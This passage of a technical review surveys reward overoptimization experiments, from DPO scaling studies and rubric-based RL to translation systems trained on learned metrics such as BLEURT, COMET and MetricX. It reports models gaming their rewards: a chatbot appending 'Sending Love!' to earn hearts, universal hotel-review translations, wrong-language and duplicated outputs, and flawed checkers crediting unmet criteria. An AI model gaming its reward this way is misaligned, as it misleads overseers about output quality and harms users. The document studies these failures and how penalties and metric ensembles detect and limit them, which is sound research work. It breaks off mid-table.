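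DPO doesn't query a reward model during training, so it should avoid overoptimization if repeatedly querying a flawed one is the only cause. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model's gold score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its summary to the one in the dataset.

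With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Many runs with loose limits on KL divergence did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In these methods one network is both the policy and the reward model, so a small network is also a small proxy, and small proxies did badly in the earlier experiments too. The results are therefore consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

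Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. So the data support a curve that rises and then falls as *d* increases, but don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause may differ from that in ordinary RLHF. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and the training objective leaves the rest almost unconstrained. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and no comparisons involving C. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% meet this condition, but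 so do 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the model for moving almost all the probability to C, even if C is a very bad answer.

They tested this with a small network that generated sequences of three possible actions and learned from a single preference. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data. Ordinary RLHF scores such new answers during training, though badly, while these methods never sample or score them. In both cases, the problem comes from answers that the human data barely cover.

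The models, particularly the weaker ones, again exploited length, among other features. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the win rates at different KL levels but didn't stop the decline.

### What newer models show

Researchers have since reproduced the rise and fall with larger models. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a learned reward model's scores kept climbing during training while scores from the 340-billion-parameter gold reward model dropped.

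*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of proxy. Each medical or science question came with a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checked which criteria the answer met, and the proxy reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For the gold reward, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria.

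With GPT-4o-mini as the checker during training, the reward rose sharply while the gold score leveled off. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three gold models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. A common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still improving when training ended.

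So a better scorer can delay the fall in the gold score, perhaps beyond the range an experiment covers. *APLOT* (2025) also reports that a modified way of training the reward model kept the gold score rising throughout a best-of-n test. Whether the score falls also depends on which measure is used as gold. When strong judges compared answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the starting model to the one Mahmoud and colleagues had trained with the stronger checker. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

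In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) came closest to repeating the original study's sweep of model sizes with current methods. Their proxy reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold reward model was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on Reddit votes. They trained policies with an online version of DPO, which compares fresh answers throughout training, and rated the results with Elo scores, the chess ratings calculated from wins and losses.

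Larger proxies helped here as well. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the immediate-answer proxy from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719. Between their peak and the end of training, policies' gold ratings fell by an average of 60 points with immediate-answer proxies and 130 with reasoning proxies. Some of the best runs peaked within a few dozen steps of the end, so they may not have run long enough to show a substantial fall. Even policies with high gold ratings could have problems. At the peak of one run, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

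The effect of policy size is less settled. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the 460 steps for two smaller policies. This looks like the faster exploitation by larger policies that Gao and colleagues expected but didn't find. However, Gao and colleagues measured the peak in KL divergence rather than training steps, and the larger policy may simply have moved away from its starting point faster. Mahmoud and colleagues' results agree better with Gao and colleagues' finding, since the share of wrongly credited criteria grew by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

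### Tests with human ratings

All the gold scores in these newer experiments come from models. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead used human ratings as the gold, including MQM ratings of translations from WMT. For these tests, they took translations that several people had rated and used one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the gold. They then gradually put more weight on the translations with high proxy scores, without training a policy.

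They show that for small amounts of optimization, the gold's gain is approximately

$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Since *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, this is *Ad* + *Bd*², which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula when *B* is negative. They estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At 0.10 nats, the average gain on the WMT data was 0.85 on the raters' scale, and the predictions were off by 0.085 on average. Leaving out the *B* term raised the average error to 0.130, so the curve already bends measurably at 0.10 nats.

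This supports the beginning of the curve with real human judgments, but 0.10 nats is very little optimization. Even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats, and the peak in the best-of-n example above is at 6.25. Choi and colleagues do not predict whether the gain later turns into a loss. Their proxy for translations was also a person rather than a learned metric, so it may have had different weaknesses.

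Meta has tested much stronger optimization on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live experiment with at least a million prompts per version, the model with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the model with a weight of 0, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

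The model was still earning more hearts at the highest weight, so by that measure there was no overoptimization. But the helpfulness score fell as the weight rose, and the safety score was lower for both versions trained on hearts. With too much weight on the reward, the chatbot also began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so these endings were an easy way to earn one. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts as a stand-in for user satisfaction, and their experiment shows that people's actual reactions can keep improving while the model gets worse in ways those reactions don't capture.

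## Does the same happen when a translation metric is the training reward?

Training a translation system on a learned metric can also raise the score while the translations get worse, but it doesn't always. Some systems improved by nearly every measure until training stopped. Others failed completely, producing text in the wrong language or the same sentence about a hotel for hundreds of different inputs.

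Most of the experiments that established this are from 2021 to 2024. Their systems and metrics are now outdated, but the same failures recurred in 2026 with larger models and newer metrics.

### Early experiments with BLEURT

For years, researchers had trained translation systems to raise BLEU, with little benefit. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, replaced BLEU with BLEURT, a learned metric that uses the language model BERT to compare a translation with a reference translation. They wanted to know whether this would improve the translations or only teach the system to "hack the BERT model with meaningless sequences".

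For each source sentence, the system produced ten candidate translations, and BLEURT scored them. Training then raised the system's own score for the best candidate relative to the worst until the gap reached a set margin. Shu and colleagues kept the version with the highest BLEURT score on validation data.

| Into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
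| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

BLEURT rose in all four language pairs, while BLEU fell in three, including by 8 points for Japanese. To see which metric was right, the team showed crowd workers translations from before and after training, next to the reference translation, for every language pair except Romanian. The workers found that the trained system covered more of the meaning in 23% of cases and less in 17%. Its accuracy of meaning was better in 24% of cases and worse in 22%, though for Japanese it was better in 26% and worse in 29%. Its fluency was better and worse equally often.

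Each language pair had only 50 sentences, so these differences amount to a handful of sentences. The results show that the system hadn't collapsed into nonsense, but they don't rule out a small decline for Japanese.

The team also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one case, the reference translation mentioned "recent scientific achievements", and the system changed "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "latest scientific breakthroughs". The new wording is closer to the reference in meaning, but it doesn't raise the BLEU score. Shu and colleagues concluded that the system wasn't simply hacking BLEURT, although they noticed that changing only a person's surname could shift the BLEURT score considerably.

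Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, did get meaningless sequences. They trained systems on each of six metrics separately, translating German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They used minimum risk training, which is closely related to policy-gradient training, with 12 candidate translations per sentence.

The table shows how three metrics had changed by the time BLEURT, the training reward, peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

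| Direction | Training steps | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15% | −435% | −100% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29% | −349% | −97% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2% | −8% | −51% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | +3% | −1% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +2% | +12% | −7% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | +1% | −4% |

The German test set had 3,003 sentences. The system wrote the same garbled text about a hotel with a good location and helpful staff for 689 of them, regardless of the English source. For another 386, it wrote a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 when the reference translation was "123", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

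Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference translation. The system's original training data contained many hotel reviews, so the system could already produce sentences of this kind easily. Their high BLEURT scores then made them more and more likely.

Translation into German didn't collapse at once. Earlier in the run, BLEURT and COMET both rose while BLEU fell, much as in the 2021 experiment. Translation into English never collapsed. BLEURT rose only slightly and peaked within 550 steps, so these systems apparently never found a universal translation. Shu and colleagues had tested only translation into English, which may be why they didn't see one either.

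Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse in any translation direction. From English to German, COMET rose by 13% and BLEURT by 2%, while BLEU fell by 15%. In the other directions, BLEU fell by 3% to 12%. Nobody rated these translations, so it isn't clear whether the lower BLEU scores meant worse translations or just different wording.

Metrics that aren't trained on human ratings can also have this problem. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, caused a collapse in five of the six translation directions. From German to English, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

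### Keeping the best of eight

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) tested more combinations of models and metrics. It used QE metrics as the reward, so training needed only source sentences. The method was a simple loop:

1. Take 1,024 source sentences.
2. Have the system write eight translations of each.
3. Score them with the QE metric and keep the highest-scoring one.
4. Fine-tune the system on the translations kept, then start again with new sentences.

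Each round applies best-of-8 and then trains the system to imitate the selected translations. The researchers ran 10 rounds with Llama-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 with NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had first fine-tuned both models on human translations.

The experiments covered two models, three QE metrics (COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM and UniTE-MUP) and two groups of languages, for 12 settings in total. The high-resource group was English to and from German and Chinese. The low-resource group, which had less training data, was Ukrainian to and from English and Czech. Each system learned all four directions in its group at once. BLEURT was the main held-out metric.

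When COMET-QE-DA was the reward, BLEURT declined in three of the four settings while the reward rose. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, and in the third it fell from the start.

The worst result with this reward came from NLLB on the low-resource languages. The average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. With UniTE-MUP as the reward, BLEURT ended even lower, at 39.4. BLEURT can itself be badly wrong, as the hotel sentence shows, but the lexical metric chrF also fell in the COMET-QE-DA run, from 39.5 to 20.7. The researchers read the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language.

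The averages also hide large differences between directions, as a single training run improved one direction and made others much worse. From English to Ukrainian, both COMET and BLEURT improved by about 2 points. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1.

COMET wasn't the reward in this run, but it is closely related to COMET-QE-DA. The researchers suspect that both metrics handle translations into the wrong language badly. This is plausible because COMET's encoder is multilingual, so it can place a sentence with the right meaning close to the reference translation even if the sentence is in the wrong language.

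COMET-QE-DA, the system's training reward, scored two faulty translations of one Chinese sentence above a correct one. The correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version followed by five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone", scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the system was supposed to translate into English.

### Why a rare error can take over

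Translations that were too long or in the wrong language were uncommon early in training but became much more common later. Repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring of eight translations can produce this pattern even if the metric never changes.

Suppose that 1% of a system's translations are in the wrong language, and that the metric always scores these above correct ones. If the highest-scoring of eight candidates is kept each time, 7.7% of the kept translations will be in the wrong language, since that is the chance that at least one of the eight is (1 − 0.99⁸). If the system learns to make the error at the new rate after each round, the share will rise to 47% in the second round and 99% in the third.

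Starting with an error rate of 0.1% would delay this by only about one round. Real collapses take longer, because metrics don't always favor the error and a round of fine-tuning doesn't copy the error's frequency exactly. But the example shows why a small sample of outputs from early in training can look fine shortly before a collapse.

### A penalty for obvious errors

To fix this, the researchers checked each candidate with two simple rules. They used a language detector to test whether it was in the right language, and they compared its length with the source's. They took the acceptable range of length ratios from the human translations used for fine-tuning. A candidate that failed either check received a reward of minus infinity, so the loop never kept it when an acceptable candidate was available.

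The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test data. In each pair of numbers, the first is for training without the penalty and the second for training with it.

| | Starting model | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| Llama-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
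| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

Even without the penalty, 8 of the 12 systems beat their starting model. This is partly because the researchers tested the version of each system that had done best on development data, which can hide a later decline. Stopping early kept some of the gains when BLEURT rose before it fell, but it wasn't enough for NLLB on the low-resource languages.

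With the penalty, 11 of the 12 systems improved. The exception was NLLB with UniTE-MUP on the high-resource languages, where the researchers suspect errors that neither rule could detect. For example, invented content of normal length in the right language would pass both checks. Language detectors are also unreliable for languages with very little text.

Professional translators then compared the starting model's translations with those of a Llama-2 system trained with the penalty. They rated the trained system's translation as better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they show that training rarely made translations worse, but not how often it improved them. The translators didn't see output from any of the collapsed systems, so the evidence for those declines comes from automatic metrics and the researchers'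 reading.

The researchers also tried minimum risk training on NLLB, and again the reward rose while BLEURT fell, so the problem wasn't specific to this training loop.

### The wrong language again, in 2026

Wrong-language output was still a problem two years later, with a stronger metric and a larger model. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that covers about 100 languages. They used a policy-gradient method, sampling eight translations of each source sentence and scoring them with the version of MetricX-24 that needs no reference translation.

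Before training, the model wrote in the wrong language 7.7% of the time. After training on the MetricX score alone, it did so 92.4% of the time. The training included a KL penalty, but at the strength used it didn't prevent this increase.

Liu and colleagues found a stranger exploit in a preliminary test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which learned to write the translation twice in 100% of its outputs. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference translation, and when there is one, the reference comes after the translation in the metric's input. The second copy therefore appeared where a reference would normally be, and it matched the first copy perfectly. The larger models didn't learn to do this.

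To repair the reward, the team added two checks. A language detector gave any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. A word-alignment score measured how well the words of the source and the translation matched. If a 10-word source has a 20-word translation and there are 10 matching pairs, all of the source words are matched but only half of the translation's words are. The score combines these two shares, 1 and 0.5, into 0.67, so it drops both when content is missing and when content is added.

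In the table, spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU, and xCOMET is a learned metric. The team gave output in the wrong language the minimum xCOMET score. Both scores are averages over translations from a set of representative languages.

| Training reward | Wrong language | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 12.4 | 70.8 |
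| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check solved the problem it targeted, but spBLEU was still 3 points below its starting value, while xCOMET was 5 points above. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to translations with added content. These averaged 79 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 62 for the reference translations. But the starting model's translations were even longer, at 83 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

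Adding word alignment to the reward raised spBLEU above its starting value and lowered xCOMET only slightly. Human annotators also compared the final system with the starting model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the final system in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, with 34% ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the final system in 51% of cases and the starting model in 10%, with 39% ties. So training on a learned metric could still improve translations once the reward also covered errors that the metric missed.

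### Training with gains on most metrics

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2026), Ramos, Almeida and colleagues report no collapse. They used xCOMET, which marks errors and rates their severity, to reward each token separately instead of giving the whole translation one score. A token earned 8 points if it was correct, 4 if it was in a minor error, 2 in a major error and 1 in a critical one. They then trained the system on these rewards with a version of PPO.

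The experiments trained NLLB and two language models, Tower and Gemma, with a translation metric as the reward. The table shows Tower's English-to-German scores before and after this training.

| | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | xCOMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.1 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 67.3 |
| After | 46.9 | 65.6 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 71.8 | 71.2 |

All six metrics rose, as they did for NLLB and Gemma on the same test set. The agreement matters because BLEU and chrF are lexical and work very differently from xCOMET, so they are unlikely to share its errors. Two professional translators also rated 200 of NLLB's English-to-German translations from an older test set on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average scores rose from 64.5 and 54.2 before the training to 66.9 and 56.1 after it.

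Not every metric improved on every test. With NLLB, chrF fell from 67.6 to 60.1 for English to French and from 67.7 to 61.2 for French to English. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the reward favors correct meaning over matching characters, so good translations may differ more from the reference. This doesn't explain why BLEU, which also measures overlap with the reference, rose slightly for both language directions.

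The points assigned to each error severity also affected the results. Penalties based on the usual MQM weights left most of NLLB's English-to-French scores nearly unchanged. Awarding 25, 5, 1 and 0 points made the translations much worse, and the xCOMET score fell from 91.1 to 84.6. So a team can use a good metric and still get poor results if it converts the metric's output into a reward badly.

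The team stopped training when the rewards leveled off. This is a sensible way to build a translation system, but it means the experiment doesn't show what would happen under further optimization.

### When COMET rises and BLEU falls

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that is harder to interpret in *Translation with Thought*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, to reason briefly before translating, using 20,000 sentence pairs from areas such as law, medicine and fiction. They compared five rewards for translation quality: BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, and BLEU combined with each of the other two.

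When COMET or CometKiwi was the only reward, the reward went up while BLEU dropped rapidly. Ye and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that the model was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. However, they write in the caption to their graph of these runs that translation quality improved in every setting. They don't report human ratings that could settle the question.

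A lower BLEU score doesn't prove that translations are worse. If the reference translation is "The meeting was canceled because of the snow", then "They called off the meeting due to snow" is a good translation that shares few phrases with it. A system that moves toward freer wording will lose BLEU points even if its translations stay accurate. In the 2021 experiment, crowd workers found no clear harm even where BLEU had dropped by 8 points.

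The drop to 1.5 spBLEU in Liu and colleagues' experiment does reflect a real error, because a language detector confirmed that nearly all the output was in the wrong language. Copied source words would also be a real error, but a paraphrase might not be. A modest fall in BLEU is therefore a reason to read the translations, or have people rate them, before calling it overoptimization.

Ye and colleagues responded by adding BLEU to the reward, and the model then improved on both BLEU and COMET at once. But because BLEU was now part of the reward, its rise was no longer independent evidence of quality. Yan and colleagues had a better check when they combined BLEURT with COMET as the reward for English-to-German translation. The system stopped repeating itself, and its score on UniTE, a learned metric that wasn't in the reward, rose by about 14.5%.

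### Comparison with the RLHF curve

Gao and colleagues' gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then declines. The closest matches in translation are the two 2024 settings where BLEURT rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The English-to-German run trained on BLEURT also improved on COMET at first, but it then collapsed, far more severely than the decline in a typical RLHF experiment. In other runs, the held-out metrics either fell from the start or never fell.

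Part of the difference may come from the kind of error. An answer can get longer a few words at a time, so a policy that exploits a preference for length can get worse gradually. A translation is either in the right language or not, and a universal translation is unrelated to its source. Once either kind of bad output scores higher than a correct translation, there may be no intermediate stage to slow the decline.

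Averaging can also make sudden failures look gradual. If four translation directions collapse at different times, their average declines in steps, and with a hundred directions the steps would be hard to see. The curves Gao and colleagues report are also averages.

The two sets of curves also have different horizontal axes. Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the square root of the KL divergence, while the translation researchers plotted theirs against training steps or rounds. If a system moves away from its starting model at an increasing rate, a decline that is smooth when plotted against KL divergence can look sudden when plotted against steps. Without KL measurements, we can't tell whether the translation runs follow Gao and colleagues' formulas. The similar curve that Choi and colleagues found in translation ratings doesn't answer this question, because they weren't optimizing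 against a learned metric.

Model size also seems to have a different effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* reports the opposite for NLLB models of 0.6, 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, where BLEURT gains increased with size. But these runs used the penalty for output in the wrong language or of the wrong length, which removed the easiest ways to exploit the metric. They show that larger models made better use of the reward with this penalty, but not whether larger models would have collapsed sooner without it.

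## What stands in for true quality in these experiments?

Every experiment on overoptimization needs a gold standard to stand in for true quality. Researchers have used larger reward models, metrics left out of the optimization, and human raters.

The choice of stand-in for true quality can reverse the result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that judges with the list of criteria preferred the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong checker, while judges without the list preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts.

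| Gold | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model that labeled the proxy's training data | What the proxy failed to learn from the labels | Errors in the labels |
| Held-out metric | Errors that only the proxy makes | Errors that both scorers make |
| Human raters | Errors that all automatic scorers make | Small changes, and faults that people overlook |

### A gold that wrote the labels

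Gao and colleagues' gold reward model also labeled their proxies' training data, so any divergence between the two comes from what the proxies failed to learn. Real RLHF also has a gap between the labels people give and what they want, and Gao and colleagues describe the absence of this gap as the main limitation of their work. Suppose the gold model scores confident-sounding answers slightly too high. A proxy trained on its labels will do the same, and optimization will make the answers sound more confident. Both scores will then rise, even if people find the answers worse.

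A falling gold score is good evidence that the proxy has failed, but a rising one is weaker evidence that people would like the answers. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models' scores correlate with one another. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy's scores are closer to the gold model's than to people's judgments, quality as people see it could start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

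### Scoring one metric's choices with another

Translation researchers usually check a system with a held-out metric. A system that exploits a flaw in COMET should gain nothing on BLEURT, unless BLEURT has the same flaw. But the two metrics have a lot in common, since both were trained on WMT's human ratings.

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, saw how a held-out metric can mislead. They trained a translation system to predict the score that MetricX-QE, a QE metric, would give each of its translations. The system then generated 1,024 translations of each sentence, and they kept the one with the best predicted score. COMET, the held-out metric, rose from 85.8 to 86.5, a statistically significant gain. Professional raters, however, found slightly more errors. The MQM score went from 1.81 to 2.07 (lower is better), although this difference wasn't significant.

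Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the problem more systematically. They sampled 128 translations of each source segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. They then used each of many metrics to select one translation per segment, with QE decoding for QE metrics and MBR decoding for the rest, and scored every selection with all the metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which uses no metric and takes the model's most probable token at each step.

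The table shows some of the results, averaged over 14 language pairs. Each row is a way of choosing the translation, and each column is a metric that scored the result. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others.

| Chosen with | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
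| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each evaluation metric's score was best when the same metric selected the translations. Selection with a closely related metric also improved scores a lot; for example, MetricX-QE selection improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.90. Selection with any of the learned metrics improved the MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi scores but lowered chrF.

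The table alone can't show whether the translations got better, because xCOMET scores should rise either if MetricX selects better translations or if it makes the same mistakes as xCOMET.

### What the raters preferred

Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark errors under MQM in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese to English. The same rater assessed all the translations of a segment, so differences in harshness between raters didn't affect the comparison.

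Selection with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. It did significantly worse in some cases, such as with MetricX from Chinese to English and with MetricX-QE from English to Malayalam. The raters found MetricX-QE's selections worse than the greedy translations overall, although six other learned metrics scored the selections higher. COMET-22 and BLEURT scored the selections lower, so a researcher who happened to use either as the held-out metric would have noticed the problem.

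In one example, the Chinese source says that a seller hasn't shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. Both MetricX and xCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 11 error points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation. MetricX gave the wrong translation the better score, and xCOMET-XXL rated both as almost perfect. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-23-XXL agreed with the rater and scored the wrong translation lower.

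Selecting with a group of metrics worked better. The best version ranked all 128 translations by each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. Suppose a bad translation ranks 1st on one metric but 80th and 90th on two others, while a good one ranks 10th on all three. Their average ranks are 57 and 10, so the good one is chosen.

This ensemble combined learned metrics, such as MetricX, COMET-22 and BLEURT, with lexical ones. It significantly beat greedy decoding overall and came first in five of the six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics overrate different bad translations, so an error in one metric has less influence on the choice. Combining metrics would not help with an error they all share.

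Only one rater assessed each translation, so the study can't show how consistent the ratings were. Rater noise could hide a small benefit of single-metric selection, but it is less likely to explain the significant losses.

### Why earlier raters preferred MBR translations

Several earlier studies had found that a single metric was enough. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the English-to-German error score from 2.03 to 1.57 or 1.66, depending on the version of BLEURT. The baseline was beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step. Tomani and colleagues used the same method to lower the error score from 1.81 to 1.41.

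Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the translation model explains the difference. Older systems often wrote awkward sentences, so there was plenty of room for a metric that favored fluent ones to help. Gemini's translations were already fluent, and on most language pairs single-metric selection made them less accurate. For Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX lowered the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In MBR decoding, MetricX compares the translations with one another and not with the source, so a translation with a fluent mistake can be selected if the mistake appears in many samples.

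The older results only partly fit this explanation. Major English-to-German errors fell most in terminology, from 151 to 98, and awkward style, from 66 to 46. But mistranslations also fell, from 70 to 58, and omissions fell from 18 to 7, so the benefits weren't limited to fluency and style.

A weaker translation model doesn't always benefit more, either. In the same study, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised a 375-million-parameter system's rating from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6, but lowered a 93-million-parameter system's rating from 4.31 to 3.55. Selection with a metric may work best when the candidates are good enough to choose from but the usual output still has many errors.

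The choice of metric could also matter. The earlier successes with MBR decoding used BLEURT, and Kovacs and colleagues' raters didn't see any translations that BLEURT alone had selected. BLEURT's scores agreed with their ratings about as well as MetricX's did, which suggests that selecting with BLEURT wouldn't have helped. But this check used only translations already chosen for rating, not all 128 samples.

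Two other explanations look weaker. One is the smaller number of samples, which fell from about 1,000 in the 2021 study to 128, but Tomani and colleagues had gained from MBR decoding with only 50. The other is that the metrics had trouble with unfamiliar text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts. Kovacs and colleagues wondered whether this was the case but found no clear pattern, and single-metric selection did worse than greedy decoding even on English-to-German news. The studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

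Even in the older experiments, a higher metric score didn't always mean a better translation. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, ran MBR decoding with BLEURT on 1,024 samples at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model choose less probable words more often, so BLEURT has more unusual translations to select from. Each pair of numbers below gives the result for the lower temperature first.

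| | BLEURT (used for selection) | COMET (held out) | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 78.6 → 79.6 | 61.9 → 60.0 | 1.04 → 1.26 |
| English to Chinese | 67.2 → 68.9 | 44.1 → 45.1 | 3.61 → 4.40 |
| German to English | 76.1 → 76.4 | 62.8 → 60.5 | 1.07 → 1.25 |
| Chinese to English | 70.2 → 70.1 | 43.4 → 41.8 | 3.02 → 3.38 |

At the higher temperature, BLEURT scores rose in three of the four translation directions, but professional translators found more errors in all four. COMET scores correctly fell in three directions but rose from English to Chinese, where the translations had worsened most.

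Both temperatures still gave better translations than beam search. In three translation directions, BLEURT rose from beam search to the lower temperature and again to the higher one, while human-rated quality rose and then fell. This is overoptimization with human ratings as the gold standard, which Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes call "reward over-fitting". However, they couldn't afford human ratings for all their settings and chose which ones to evaluate largely by BLEURT score. Their results give a few reliable points rather than a full curve like Gao and colleagues'.

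### How selection distorts a metric

An average score can rise because every translation gets slightly better or because a minority gets undeserved credit. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) looked at individual segments to see which had happened. They use the term "metric interference" for the problem that occurs when a metric influences a system's output and the same metric, or a related one, then evaluates that output.

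They generated 20 English-to-Chinese translations per segment with Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and selected one by MBR decoding with COMET.

| | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.2 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
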